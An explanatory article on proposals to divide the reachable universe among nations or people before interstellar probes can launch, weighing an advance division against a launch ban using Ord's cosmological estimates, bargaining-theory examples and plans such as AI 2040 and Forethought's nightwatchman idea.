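# Dividing the reachable universe in advance to remove the incentive to launch first

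## What an advance division is, and what there is to divide

In an advance division, parties agree who may use which stars or galaxies, or what share each gets, before any of them can get there. People who propose one want to prevent a launch race, in which rivals try to claim resources first by sending spacecraft earlier, faster or at greater cost than they otherwise would.

Suppose two powers, A and B, have each built an uncrewed craft that can fly to another star, set up industry there from local material and send out more craft like itself. Both would rather wait, because their engines improve every year and neither has decided what it would do with a galaxy. But A cannot see everything that B is building. If B launches tonight and A waits ten years, A's craft may find B's machines already at work everywhere they arrive. B reasons the same way about A. So both launch early, perhaps in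 secret, with worse craft and instructions that nobody has thought through. If they had agreed beforehand that A gets one half of the sky and B the other, a head start would win B nothing in A's half, provided that both expected the agreement to hold. Most of the dispute is about whether they could expect it to hold.

The craft would be probes, which no one has yet built, and the case that they are possible rests on calculation. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) describes earlier work in which he and a colleague outlined how a civilisation could use a small fraction of one solar system to send replicating probes to every reachable galaxy, where they would copy themselves again to settle its stars. The payloads he lists from the literature on such probes range from less than a millionth of a gram to 500 tons. Most of the probes would be copies made by earlier probes. *Space governance*, a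 profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compares a probe to an acorn, which turns earth and sunlight into an oak that drops many more acorns. A short burst of launches might therefore settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle, and it would be hard to undo.

### How much there is

Galaxies outside our neighbourhood are receding because the space between them and us is growing, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Gravity holds smaller structures together despite this expansion, so the Milky Way will stay bound to the other 54 members of its Local Group, the small collection of galaxies around it. A probe sent to anything farther away has a destination that recedes during the flight.

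That alone would not put a galaxy out of reach for ever. The acceleration of the expansion does. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works from the standard cosmological model, in which distances between groups of galaxies end up doubling every 12 billion years. Each further billion years of flight takes the probe past fewer new galaxies, and the total approaches a limit. Ord states the limit in light-years (the distance light covers in a year), measured on today's map with later stretching factored out. Light that set off at the Big Bang could cover 62.9 billion light-years in infinite time. It has covered 46.4 billion so far. What remains is the farthest that anything leaving now can get:

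62.9 − 46.4 = 16.5 billion light-years

Ord calls everything within that radius the affectable universe, or more plainly, the reachable universe. It holds less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe. *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) gives nearly the same numbers, 62.90 and 46.20, a difference of 16.7. Both results assume that dark energy, the unknown component that makes the expansion accelerate, keeps a constant density. If it thinned out quickly enough, the expansion would stop accelerating and there would be no finite limit. Ord reports that measurements put the relevant parameter within about 10% of the constant-density value, but he does not consider the question settled.

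Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies. He multiplies its volume by an estimated density of 0.0009 galaxies for every cube of space a million light-years on a side, which gives 17.5 billion, and rounds to reflect the uncertainty. An equal division among about 8 billion people would give each person two and a half galaxies. Ord's range for the number of stars is 10²¹ to 10²³, or between 125 billion and 12.5 trillion per person.

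Ord's figure of 20 billion is a count of galaxies, which vary enormously in size, though it is sometimes quoted as 20 billion Milky Ways, as if it measured mass. He puts the starlight output of the Milky Way at 4 × 10³⁷ watts and that of the whole reachable universe at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, one billion times as much. By light output, an equal share for each living person is about an eighth of a Milky Way. Anyone drafting a division would have to choose a unit, because "one galaxy" could mean a giant or a faint dwarf.

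All these numbers also assume travel at close to the speed of light. A probe travelling at a tenth of that speed would reach a tenth as far. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, it would have access to a thousandth of the matter, or some 20 million galaxies, one for every 400 people. Nobody knows which of these estimates is right, which makes it hard to write an agreement that specifies how much each party will get.

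The sphere is also shrinking, with about three galaxies a year becoming permanently unreachable. Ord does not really see this as a reason to hurry. A year's delay loses one part in 5 billion of the total, and makes up for this if it makes the probes faster by even that proportion. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, a hundred million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. A civilisation that stayed at home would be confined to the Local Group only after some 150 billion years. A single power without competitors could therefore deliberate for a million years and lose very little, so the pressure to launch soon comes from having a rival.

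### Light delay

Messages, like probes, cannot travel faster than light. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is 4.2 light-years away, so a reply from a settlement there would arrive about eight and a half years after the question was sent. People could still conduct a negotiation or a lawsuit at that pace. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy to ours, is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a question and its answer would take about five million years, many times longer than our species has existed.

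Contact with Andromeda need never end, because it belongs to the Local Group. But Ord points out that a craft that travels past about 8.2 billion light-years, half the reachable radius, can never come home or get a signal home. Around 2 billion galaxies lie within that distance, and the region beyond it makes up seven-eighths of the reachable volume. The parties on Earth could therefore never find out whether anyone had kept to an agreement in most of the territory it divided.

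### What the parties could divide, and who could receive it

An agreement to divide space could allocate regions, percentage shares or permissions to launch. These options differ considerably in what they require the parties to do, but proposals in this field often don't distinguish between them.

A division by region gives each party named galaxies or a slice of the sky. A breach is easy to define as one party's probe operating in another party's galaxy. Valuing the regions is harder. Half of the reachable volume lies in the outermost fifth of the radius, and the trip there takes roughly 30 billion years or more even at the speed of light, so the parties would have to agree on how many of those galaxies are worth one nearby. The expansion of space also slows a coasting craft, and Ord suggests that a probe could keep up its speed by stopping along the way and accelerating again after each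 stop. A claim to distant galaxies may therefore be worth little without the right to stop in nearer galaxies that belong to someone else.

Percentage shares postpone that bargaining. A party could hold 10% of whatever turns out to be reachable, for example, without anyone having to guess today how fast probes will fly. But someone must eventually turn the percentages into a map, and the parties will then quarrel over who gets the near regions and who gets the far ones.

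Launch permissions set who may send probes, when, and what the probes may carry, without assigning ownership of the destinations. Inspectors can check compliance before departure, on or near Earth, where light delay hardly matters. But unless a permission's conditions somehow travel with the craft, it does nothing to settle a dispute between two probes that reach the same star.

Any of these can come in instalments, an approach known as staged allocation. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests assigning everything within 1,000 light-years now and leaving each further 1,000-light-year shell to a later competition or civic process. Taken literally, this would require more than 16 million rounds to reach the edge of the reachable universe, and the early rounds would not leave the Milky Way. But people could correct a bad rule between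 rounds.

Who receives the claims is a separate choice. States are the obvious candidates, because they sign treaties and would probably control the launch sites. The claims could also go to individuals. An equal share for everyone alive does not depend on how powerful their governments are, but it needs a rule about who counts. One reader of the LessWrong essay objected that people would clone themselves.

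The remaining candidates for a share are value systems, meaning ethical or religious outlooks, regardless of who holds them. 80,000 Hours notes that whoever runs the launches could determine which values and governing structures leave Earth, and that these might then persist for an extraordinarily long time. In a galaxy where no one on Earth can intervene, a probe's instructions may matter far more than the nationality of whoever sent it.

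### How the question reached current planning

People worried about racing well before anyone proposed a detailed scheme of division. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson argued in "Burning the Cosmic Commons" that an expanding species would feel pressure to spend more and more of its resources on further settlement. Sandberg's January 2018 report considered two groups from the same civilisation, each trying to claim as much of the universe as it could. 80,000 Hours later listed ways to "allocate property in advance" among the promising things to work out, and estimated that fewer than five people were researching space governance with a focus on the very long run.

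For most of this time, the subject could be treated as a puzzle about the remote future. That changed with the expectation that AI able to replace human researchers would compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, so that the means to grab resources beyond Earth might arrive within the working lives of people now in office. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) set out this expectation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and say that the design of a legal framework for claims on such resources should start now.

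Detailed proposals appeared in July and August 2026. The July proposal is part of *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, from 2030 to 2040. According to the LessWrong essay, which is hostile to this part of the plan, the scenario's space supplement would give people sellable claims to galaxies.

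### Where the positions part

Those who favour an advance division want it in place before anyone launches, while others would ban launches and leave the claims undecided. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* leans towards the second view. It recommends delaying decisions about space governance and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary, to keep options open. Some people also think advance claims will not count, whatever the parties sign. The LessWrong essay cites "On Owning Galaxies" for the view that property rights will not survive the transition to advanced AI.

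Evidence can bear on much of this disagreement. If launching first gains little, a division has little racing to prevent, and a ban would be easier to keep. If earlier regimes for places that nobody could yet exploit, such as the deep seabed, collapsed as exploitation became feasible, that counts against signing anything early. An agreement would also have to survive shifts in power on Earth before the first launch and then remain effective across interstellar distances. One suggested remedy for the distance is a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent system aboard every probe that enforces a short list of rules at the destination and otherwise leaves the settlers alone. Even people who think all of this could work disagree about who should hold the claims and whether a division made now would permanently fix the values of the present.

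## The case for dividing before anyone launches

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for slowing down AI, contains the most detailed proposal for an advance division. It discusses galaxies only in an Epilogue and a Space Governance Supplement. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, lists its authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), a news report on the plan's release, they think that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The division depends on the rest of the plan, because two governments that could not verify a deal about computer chips would hardly believe each other's promises about other stars.

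### How the plan reaches the galaxies

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, summarises the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s the American government concludes that it cannot slow AI down alone, since China would carry on and might gain a dangerous advantage. It proposes joint regulation. China accepts because its leaders also fear losing control and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie. Because neither government trusts the other, they take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both can audit. Plan A estimates that tracing could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a government hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to build anything decisive with them.

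Both countries then raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities together. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as able as the best human minds and use them to work out how to make stronger systems safe. They also watch each other's economies, because uneven growth could also put one of them ahead. In Alexander's example, if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the American economy would be nine times the size of the Chinese one after ten years. So the governments confine AI-driven growth to zones that all parties monitor. Around 2040 they give AI systems the final say over such things as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows. People and machines work out what to do with the stars only after that, when neither power should have a head start.

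The LessWrong essay *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, which is hostile to the supplement, describes its plan as spreading sellable claims widely, perhaps with a waiting period before sale that the supplement itself calls somewhat paternalistic. A scheme in the Epilogue gives 10% of the resources to people who behaved altruistically. The supplement also considers allocating resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. A set of universal rights would apply everywhere. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), a sympathetic piece by the research organisation Forethought, quotes the supplement's suggestion that every probe bound for another star system might have to carry a nightwatchman. The nightwatchman would enforce the claims by stopping the colony from sending out more probes "to seize space resources that belong to others".

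The supplement warns of a danger in its own subject. If people expect the future to go to whoever has the most bargaining power, they will spend the intelligence explosion (the period when AI systems rapidly build better AI systems) competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* credits the supplement for this point but argues that it counts against the supplement's own position. If claims are for sale, whoever is rich when advanced AI arrives can buy up other people's galaxies. Anyone who believes this has a reason to grab as much as possible beforehand, take reckless bets, and fight any safety measure that might delay their gains. The essay argues that the altruists' 10% probably wouldn't change much, since people would find ways to game it, and people who fear permanent poverty tend to accumulate wealth.

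This objection is serious, and it applies to governments as well as investors. Dividing the universe in advance removes the reason to launch first, but it doesn't by itself reduce competition over whatever determines the shares.

### Why rivals could both prefer a deal

The general argument for a division comes from bargaining theory and does not depend on *AI 2040*. Political scientists use the same theory to explain why states settle most of their disputes without war.

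Suppose that a launch race would give party *i* an expected share p_i of the reachable universe, at a cost c_i measured in the same units. The cost includes everything the party loses by racing, including losses from a hasty launch, the risk of war on Earth, and the resources that the racers burn. Forethought describes a bad case in which settlers use up much of the energy of the stars they reach to send more probes at closer to the speed of light. Such a race could also favour "locust" value systems, whose holders want only to acquire and consume. Forethought thinks it is pretty unclear how large this waste would be.

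Racing is then worth p_i − c_i to each party, and each should accept any share above that. Take two parties, A and B, whose chances add up to 1, and call A's share under the agreement x. A accepts if x is more than p_A − c_A. B gets what remains, 1 − x, and accepts if this is more than p_B − c_B. Both conditions hold when

p_A − c_A < x < p_A + c_B

These values of x form the bargaining range, the set of divisions that every party prefers to its expected result from racing. Its width is c_A + c_B, the sum of the costs. With three or more parties, the minimum demands likewise add up to 1 minus the total costs, which leaves the parties an amount equal to the costs they avoid to share out.

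Suppose, with invented numbers, that A has a 0.7 chance of winning a race and B has a 0.3 chance, and that racing sets each of them back by the equivalent of a 0.1 share. A will then accept any share above 0.6, and B will accept any share above 0.2, which leaves up to 0.8 for A. Any agreement that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 and B the rest is therefore better for both than a race.

An equal split lies outside that range. A would rather race than accept half, unless its losses from the race itself were at least 0.2. An equal split therefore works only if the parties are evenly matched or the race would cause very large losses.

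The chances in the formula are also beliefs, and the two sides may disagree about them. Suppose A puts its own chance at 0.7, while B, which has a secret programme that it rates highly, puts its own at 0.5. If competing would lose each side 0.1, A now demands at least 0.6 and B at least 0.4, and only one division satisfies both. If B were any more confident, no division would. Mutual inspection of the kind in *AI 2040* would therefore bring the two sides' estimates closer together, as well as catching cheats.

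It is also unclear what would happen if the talks failed. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a superintelligent system with the narrow job of keeping peace between states on Earth. Its author expects the major powers to reach an agreement, as the American states did when they drew up the Constitution. Those states disagreed about the slave trade and representation, but many possible compromises were better for them than no union. A commenter replied that states today bargain knowing they could go to war if talks fail, and that a ban on war would replace that fallback with another. On Earth, the new fallback could be existing property rights. Nobody yet holds such rights over unclaimed resources in space, and a major power might reject any fallback that left it worse off than it would be without the ban.

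The commenter rightly points out that the formula assumes the parties will race if they fail to agree. If they have already agreed to prohibit racing, we can no longer use p_A − c_A to work out what A will accept, and whoever writes the default rule for unclaimed galaxies decides much of the division. The commenter thought that large enough gains from trade might still allow a compromise, but that the powers might have to settle many difficult questions at the start.

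### What each side wants the galaxies for

So far we have assumed that each extra galaxy is worth as much as the one before, but many people would not value them that way. Someone who wants a comfortable life for everyone they know could get it from a tiny fraction of one galaxy, and would be foolish to gamble that fraction for a chance at a billion more galaxies.

Suppose, for example, that the value of a share is its square root, so that a quarter of the reachable universe is worth half as much as all of it. Suppose also that the race is winner-take-all and, to isolate the effect, that racing uses up no resources. A's 0.7 chance of getting everything is then worth 0.7, the same as a guaranteed share of 0.49, because the square root of 0.49 is 0.7. B's 0.3 chance is worth the same to it as a guaranteed share of 0.09. The bargaining range for A's share therefore runs from 0.49 to 0.91. If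 value were proportional to share, the range would be the single point 0.7.

An equal split is now barely inside the range. A would still rather have half for certain, even though it has a better than two-to-one chance of winning everything.

Parties with linear values have no such reason to settle. To them, a 0.7 chance of everything is as good as a guaranteed 0.7 share. If both sides want the same galaxies for the same kind of purpose, a deal saves them only the resources the race would use up. Parties with linear values are also harder to bargain with. Suppose A has a 0.7 chance of winning and linear values, while B's values follow the square root of its share. Both then do at least as well from a deal as from a race if A's share is between 0.7 and 0.91. Because A doesn't mind the risk of racing, it can hold out for more than it would get from a rival who shared its values.

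So it matters how many people have linear values. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* argues that the number is larger than it looks. Luxury goods quickly lose their appeal as one gets more of them. But a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much negentropy (roughly, the capacity to do useful work) as one galaxy, and a mind that runs on a computer can use negentropy to live longer. On this view, the years available to a person rise almost in proportion to what they own. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible would have nearly linear values for the same reason. The paper makes this point to show that inequality in space would be much worse than it sounds. If it is correct, it also weakens the argument for a deal, because the people who look easiest to satisfy would keep wanting more.

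Differences in taste strengthen the case for dividing even when values are linear. Someone who hopes to visit or hear from the settlers will care mainly about galaxies near enough for a message to reach home, while someone who wants happy lives to exist anywhere may be content with distant ones. Suppose the near region holds 0.8 of the total value for A and 0.2 for B, and the far region holds the rest. Each gets 0.5 if they split both regions equally, but 0.8 if A takes the near region and B takes the far one. A would prefer this to a 0.7 chance of winning the whole universe, even if racing used up no resources.

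The two sides may also have different moral aims, which would allow moral trade, in which each gives up something that matters less to it in return for something that matters more. Forethought imagines Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Andy values hedonium, matter whose sole purpose is to produce pleasure, so Earl agrees to spend some of his resources on it. In return, Andy runs copies of Earl on some of his computers. Both could do better this way than if each used his galaxy only for his own ends.

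Forethought points out that this bargain would be hard to enforce. From a distance, a computer full of copies of Earl looks much like one full of hedonium. If Andy cheated, Earl might keep honoring the deal for two million years before he found out, and Andy's other trading partners could find out even later. Forethought wants the nightwatchman to be able to monitor and enforce such contracts for people who choose to have it do so.

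Some moral trades would be simpler if made before launch. Someone who cares above all about preventing torture might accept fewer galaxies in exchange for a ban that applied in every galaxy. Most other parties would give up little, since they never planned to torture anyone. But everyone would have to build the ban into their probes before they leave. In Forethought's account, if holding a star system is much easier than conquering it, the rest of the universe may be powerless to stop a cruel settlement once it exists, and it would then be too late to bargain for a ban.

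### When waiting beats launching

A deal can be better for everyone than a race and still fail, because each party must also prefer keeping it to breaking it. Suppose that a party's share under the agreement is s, that it expects others to honour this share with probability q, and that it could seize an expected share r by launching early. If it would get nothing should the agreement fail, waiting is better only when

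q·s ≥ r

With s = 0.5 and r = 0.4, q must be at least 0.8. The proposal depends on this condition. A party that thinks the others have a 25% chance of cheating should launch now, even though its share under the agreement would be larger than what it could grab.

A party's p, used in the bargaining range, is what it expects from an open race in which everyone launches as fast as they can. Its r is what it expects if it launches while the others are still waiting, which may be much higher. In the earlier example, B has a 0.3 chance in an open race and each side loses 0.1 by racing, so an agreement that gives B a share of 0.3 is well inside the bargaining range. But if a surprise launch would win B 0.4, B does better by signing and then launching, however trustworthy A is.

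Nor can the parties always solve this by adjusting the shares. Each share has to satisfy the condition for its own holder, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. If both sides have the same q, some division works only when

q ≥ r_A + r_B

If a surprise launch would win either side 0.4, q must again be at least 0.8. If it would win either side 0.6, no division works, even between parties who are certain of each other's honesty. Something must first reduce r, such as inspectors at the launch sites or a guard at the destination. In *A 2032 takeoff story*, a fictional scenario posted on LessWrong, China wins a war of drones and robots, leaves other countries their land on Earth, and takes 95% of the galaxies. If a surprise launch could win close to that much, a promise of half would give neither side a reason to wait. The real size of r is an open empirical question.

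The condition is easier to meet if the waiting party could still get something after the agreement is broken. If it could get 0.2, the required q in the first example falls from 0.8 to about 0.67. Launching early may also have drawbacks, which would reduce r.

Diminishing returns can make a deal more or less attractive. They made it more attractive in the earlier example because the race was a gamble and the deal was certain, but an agreement that may not hold is also a gamble. With square-root values, a party that could secure 0.4 for certain by launching early would need a q of about 0.89 before it preferred to wait for its half. If launching early instead gave it a 40% chance of everything and a 60% chance of nothing, a q of about 0.57 would be enough. Cautious parties are therefore more willing to wait when launching early is risky than when it would safely secure a modest share and the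 treaty might fail.

The value of q is hard to estimate. Astral Codex Ten mentions two discouraging precedents: the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, which broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years. Alexander concludes that the AI deal should finish its work within a decade or two. A division of galaxies would have to last far longer, unless the nightwatchmen could take over from the governments once the probes had left. Shifts in power before launch might lower q further.

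### Why sign early

Supporters of an advance division also argue that the sides should agree on it before anyone knows who will lead when probes become possible. Each side can then imagine losing the race, and a fair rule would protect it from that outcome while requiring it to give up little. Once one side is ahead, it will want a larger share.

80,000 Hours adds that governments may be unusually willing to put self-interest aside on questions that only matter in the very long run. Any one country is less likely than humanity as a whole to survive to a given date, so countries should care less about the very distant future than humanity does. They may even choose the option that is best for other countries, as a signal of goodwill that requires little sacrifice. 80,000 Hours concedes that this may not hold in practice. A government that signs because it hardly cares about galaxies also has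 little reason to read the terms carefully, and it may start to care once its probes are ready to launch.

The bargaining range shows what signing early can achieve. The numbers below are again illustrative. In the middle column, values are linear and racing reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. In the right-hand column, values follow the square root, the winner takes all, and racing carries no penalty.

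| A's chance of winning a race | Shares for A that both sides accept: linear values | Shares for A that both sides accept: square-root values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.36 to 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.49 to 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.64 to 0.96 |

Signing early makes a fair agreement easier to reach, though it doesn't help ensure that the sides will keep it. While they are evenly matched, they can agree on half each whether their values are linear or square-root. If A's chance of winning later rises to 0.7, A would no longer sign that agreement if it had linear values, but just about would if it had square-root values. At 0.8, A would refuse in either case.

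The table also shows how much a side could gain from the jockeying the supplement warns about. With linear values, if A raises its chance from 0.7 to 0.8 before anyone signs, the whole range moves up by a tenth of the reachable universe, or about 2 billion galaxies by Ord's count. A government that believed this would spend heavily to get ahead before the talks, and it would spend more the longer the shares remained unsettled. An early agreement would stop this, as long as both sides were sure nobody could reopen it. A rule that ignored power, such as equal shares per person, would remove the incentive. But the stronger side would sign only if the result fell within the range, and with linear values the range is narrow.

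An obvious objection to the argument for early timing is that the leading parties already know who they are. *AI 2040* itself relies on this, since China joins the deal partly because it knows it is losing. The leader's consent is harder to explain, and the plan explains it less well. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan follows the rule that America makes only good choices while every other country behaves as it naturally would. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement also objected that the plan seems to expect political leaders to adopt the AI safety community's whole way of thinking by 2028.

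A less wise leader might prefer to wait. Forethought has warned that a country or company could make a temporary technological lead permanent by grabbing unowned resources in the solar system, long before anyone reached another star. Suppose the leader, A, has a 0.7 chance of winning today, and both sides expect that to rise to 0.9 in a few years. With linear values and costs of 0.1 each, A has no reason to accept less than 0.8 now. B might still agree, because its prospects are getting worse. The bargaining argument still holds in this case, but an early agreement would not produce the even-handed division it was supposed to.

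Supporters can fairly answer that the country with the best AI in 2026 may not have the best probes when launches become possible. How uncertain we should be about who will lead is a matter of judgement, but people who expect AI to compress a century of progress into a decade should be less uncertain, because a small lead could grow very quickly.

*AI 2040* has a better answer, which is to keep the two sides equal through inspections instead of relying on neither knowing who is ahead. If both countries raise the ceiling on AI together and monitor each other's growth, neither should be far ahead when they divide the galaxies, and an equal split should be acceptable to both. The division therefore depends closely on the AI deal. If that deal collapsed in the 2030s, the two governments would start bargaining over the galaxies with a good idea of which was ahead.

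## The case for banning launches and leaving claims undecided

Governments that can't agree on shares could still agree that nobody launches for now. They would leave the galaxies unclaimed and decide ownership later, when they knew more about what they were dividing.

In the simplest version, suggested by MacAskill and Moorhouse, an international agreement would allow missions beyond the Solar System "only with a high degree of international consensus". Senior international civil servants had told them that a major new space treaty was under discussion, and they thought such a clause might pass as unobjectionable because hardly anyone in space law was thinking about other stars. The clause could also last, as the Outer Space Treaty has stood effectively unchanged since it came into force in 1967.

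Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, which MacAskill wrote later the same year, extends the rule to ownership, so that both travel beyond the Solar System and any claim to own something there would depend on international agreement. Another version would allow only missions that inspectors had verified as scientific. That exemption would be hard to police, because inspectors would have to be sure that no science probe carried the seed of a new civilisation. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no obvious reason why such a seed would have to weigh more than about 10 grams, since two grams of storage as compact as DNA could hold maps of a million people's brains.

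Together, the two works provide most of the argument for waiting, though neither opposes division in principle and both would support early thinking about who should own what.

### What waiting costs

During a ban, thousands of stars would move out of reach every second, but the yearly loss is such a small fraction of the total that Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, rejects "a grand strategy of haste." The table shows the loss for bans of different lengths.

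| Length of the ban | Galaxies lost | Fraction of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 1 in 5 billion |
| 20 years | 60 | 1 in 250 million |
| 100 years | 300 | 1 in 50 million |
| 1 million years | 3 million | 1 in 5,000 |

(Both columns start from Ord's rounded figures, so they don't match exactly.)

Delaying launches by 50 million years would lose 1% of the reachable universe. Ord finds similar proportional losses for probes travelling at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light.

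A century's ban would be worthwhile if it improved the outcome by more than one part in 50 million. Ord counts faster probes, a better chance of surviving until launch and a better use of each galaxy among the benefits of waiting. A century of thought about how to use 20 billion galaxies would surely improve the plan by more than one part in 50 million. 80,000 Hours cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom for a similar conclusion, that whether settlement goes well matters far more than when it starts, because galaxies last for billions of years and we could realistically change the launch date by only years or decades.

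However, the receding galaxies may be the smallest part of what we would lose by waiting. As long as everyone lives around one star, a single catastrophe could wipe us out. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe that distant settlements would have survived is 1 in 10,000 per year. A century's ban would then reduce what we could expect to achieve by about 1%, which is 500,000 times the loss from the receding galaxies. Supporters of a ban can answer that people could still spread out within the Solar System, and that a launch race might itself start a war. Whether we would lose little by waiting therefore depends mostly on whether waiting is more dangerous than launching, and we can't determine that from Ord's cosmology.

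### Why a ban might be easier to agree on

Governments could sign a ban on launches without deciding who gets what, much as the parties to the Antarctic Treaty set their territorial claims aside without settling them. To divide the universe, negotiators would first have to decide who gets a share and what each share is worth. Forethought's essay lists some of the questions they would face: whether future generations, past generations or digital people should get a share, what to do about people who don't value owning a distant star system, and how much to leave alone as nature reserves. MacAskill says he has no good answers. A ban would also avoid basing a permanent division on the values of the 2020s.

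Under a launch ban, every government would make the same promise, and none would have to tell its citizens that it had accepted a smaller share. A breach would be fairly easy to recognise, because any unapproved probe leaving the Solar System would violate the ban. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that other countries would be more likely to step in against a grab for resources, while they still could, if it clearly violated international law. They are discussing resources inside the Solar System, but the argument applies at least as well to probes bound for other stars, which nobody could call back once they were travelling at close to the speed of light.

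But a ban favors the side that is behind. In the earlier example, A has a 0.7 chance of winning the race and B has a 0.3 chance. Both sides give up the right to race, but A gives up more, and B gains time to catch up. A might still sign if it expected to stay ahead, or if its leaders had never thought about the matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse are counting partly on the second possibility. A clause that passes because nobody is paying attention could meet much more resistance once the leading power has probes to launch.

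### Temporary and conditional bans

MacAskill would make any new arrangement explicitly temporary. He worries that advanced AI could enforce agreements indefinitely, and he doesn't think anyone yet has the wisdom to decide how to use space. In Forethought's essay, he proposes that major new laws and institutions should need reauthorisation after a set period, such as 20 years. The period could instead be measured in computation, which might make sense if digital minds came to experience centuries in one calendar year. MacAskill quotes Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

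MacAskill's more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements and began negotiating definitive ones after five years, which came into force four years later. He reports that the temporary terms helped to bring in countries other than the United States. This is encouraging, but Intelsat's members were building something they all wanted to use. The parties to a launch ban would gain only each other's restraint, so they would have less reason to renew it.

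Governments could also adopt a ban through an "if-then" agreement, in which they accept restrictions now that take effect only if a specified event occurs. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer two possible triggers for limits on the use of space resources: the start of an intelligence explosion, or growth of the space economy to 1% of the size of Earth's. A government that regards interstellar probes as science fiction could readily sign such an agreement, since it expects never to be bound by it.

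Both triggers have problems. Governments would need a test for whether an intelligence explosion had begun. Elsewhere in their paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a marker, such as AI systems automating half of the labour of machine learning researchers, but a country that was ahead could dispute that figure for a long time. The size of the space economy is easier to measure, but it might give little warning. If the space economy doubled every year while Earth's stayed the same size, it would grow from 1% of Earth's to larger than Earth's in seven years, and inspectors would have to set up a working system within that time.

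Forethought's essay also gives a sample rule between a ban and a division. It would forbid any single country or company from harnessing most of the Sun's output, or claiming most of the accessible star systems and galaxies, this century. This caps any one claim at about half without allocating shares. The rule would prevent a monopoly, but two powers could each take 49% without breaking it, so they would still have reason to race.

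### What happens when the ban ends

The main objection to a ban is that it leaves claims to the reachable universe undecided, so each side still has a reason to prepare a launch. The incentive to launch first returns in full when the ban ends.

In the earlier condition for waiting, q·s ≥ r, s is the share that a party gets by waiting. The parties agree on s in advance under a division, but under a ban they have to guess it, because they haven't made a deal yet. A party that could seize 0.4 and trusts its rivals completely will wait for a promised 0.5. But if it is falling behind and expects to get only 0.3 from later talks, it won't wait, even with complete trust.

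Much of the preparation for a launch could be legal under a ban. A country that may not leave the Solar System could still build factories and solar collectors inside it. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the minimum energy needed to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than a minute's worth of the Sun's output. By that estimate, a country that captured one millionth of the Sun's output for ordinary industry could collect enough energy in less than two years. Governments could prevent this build-up by banning large-scale industry in space as well, but that would be a much bigger sacrifice. As Forethought's essay notes, the Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth.

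A fixed expiry date makes things worse. If a ban lapses after 20 years unless everyone renews it, each side will want its probes ready for that day, and a side that thinks it is ahead can refuse to renew. MacAskill acknowledges part of this problem in a note to Forethought's essay, where he says people might spend a huge amount of resources "jockeying for influence" when a temporary agreement came up for reauthorisation.

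The obvious remedy is for the ban to continue until the parties agree to lift it. The consensus rule already works this way if it has no end date, and it meets the objection better than a reauthorisation clause because there is no known date to prepare for. It also changes the bargaining, because nobody gets any galaxies if talks fail. Even a party that would probably win a race should then prefer half of them to none. If the ban were certain to hold, both sides would gain from any division that gave each of them something.

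No ban is certain to hold, and a party that could break it will still demand at least what it could seize. If a surprise launch would win either side 0.4, then A's share has to be between 0.4 and 0.6, even if each trusts the other completely. Extending the ban by default also gives a great deal of power to anyone who wants to block an agreement, including people who would rather nobody settled the stars. A century's delay loses only one part in 50 million, so a party can hold out for a bigger share for a very long time with little loss. The ban could become permanent without anyone choosing that, which is the sort of commitment MacAskill wanted to avoid.

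Supporters of a ban can also propose dividing the galaxies only when the ban ends. The parties would promise now not to launch until they have agreed on their shares, so the galaxies would never be both unassigned and open to launch. By then the parties should know how fast probes can fly, and they could ask superintelligent advisers how best to govern settlement. MacAskill and Moorhouse see access to such advice as the main benefit of a temporary ban.

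But MacAskill and Moorhouse also stress the advantage of bargaining before anyone knows who will lead, which a division left so late would lose. By the end of a long ban, everyone may know, and a country that had grown faster than its rivals would expect a larger share. The parties would then compete over growth instead of launches. Fixing equal shares per person today would prevent this, but that would be an advance division, with only the choice of who gets which regions left for later.

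### Whether serious delay is feasible

80,000 Hours warns that serious delays sometimes require more multilateral agreement than is feasible. Private companies have an enormous and growing industry to pursue, and governments worry about reconnaissance and about adversaries dominating space. 80,000 Hours therefore sees more promise in deciding how to resolve property disputes, or in allocating property in advance. It also acknowledges that rules written now may be worse than the ones people would write later.

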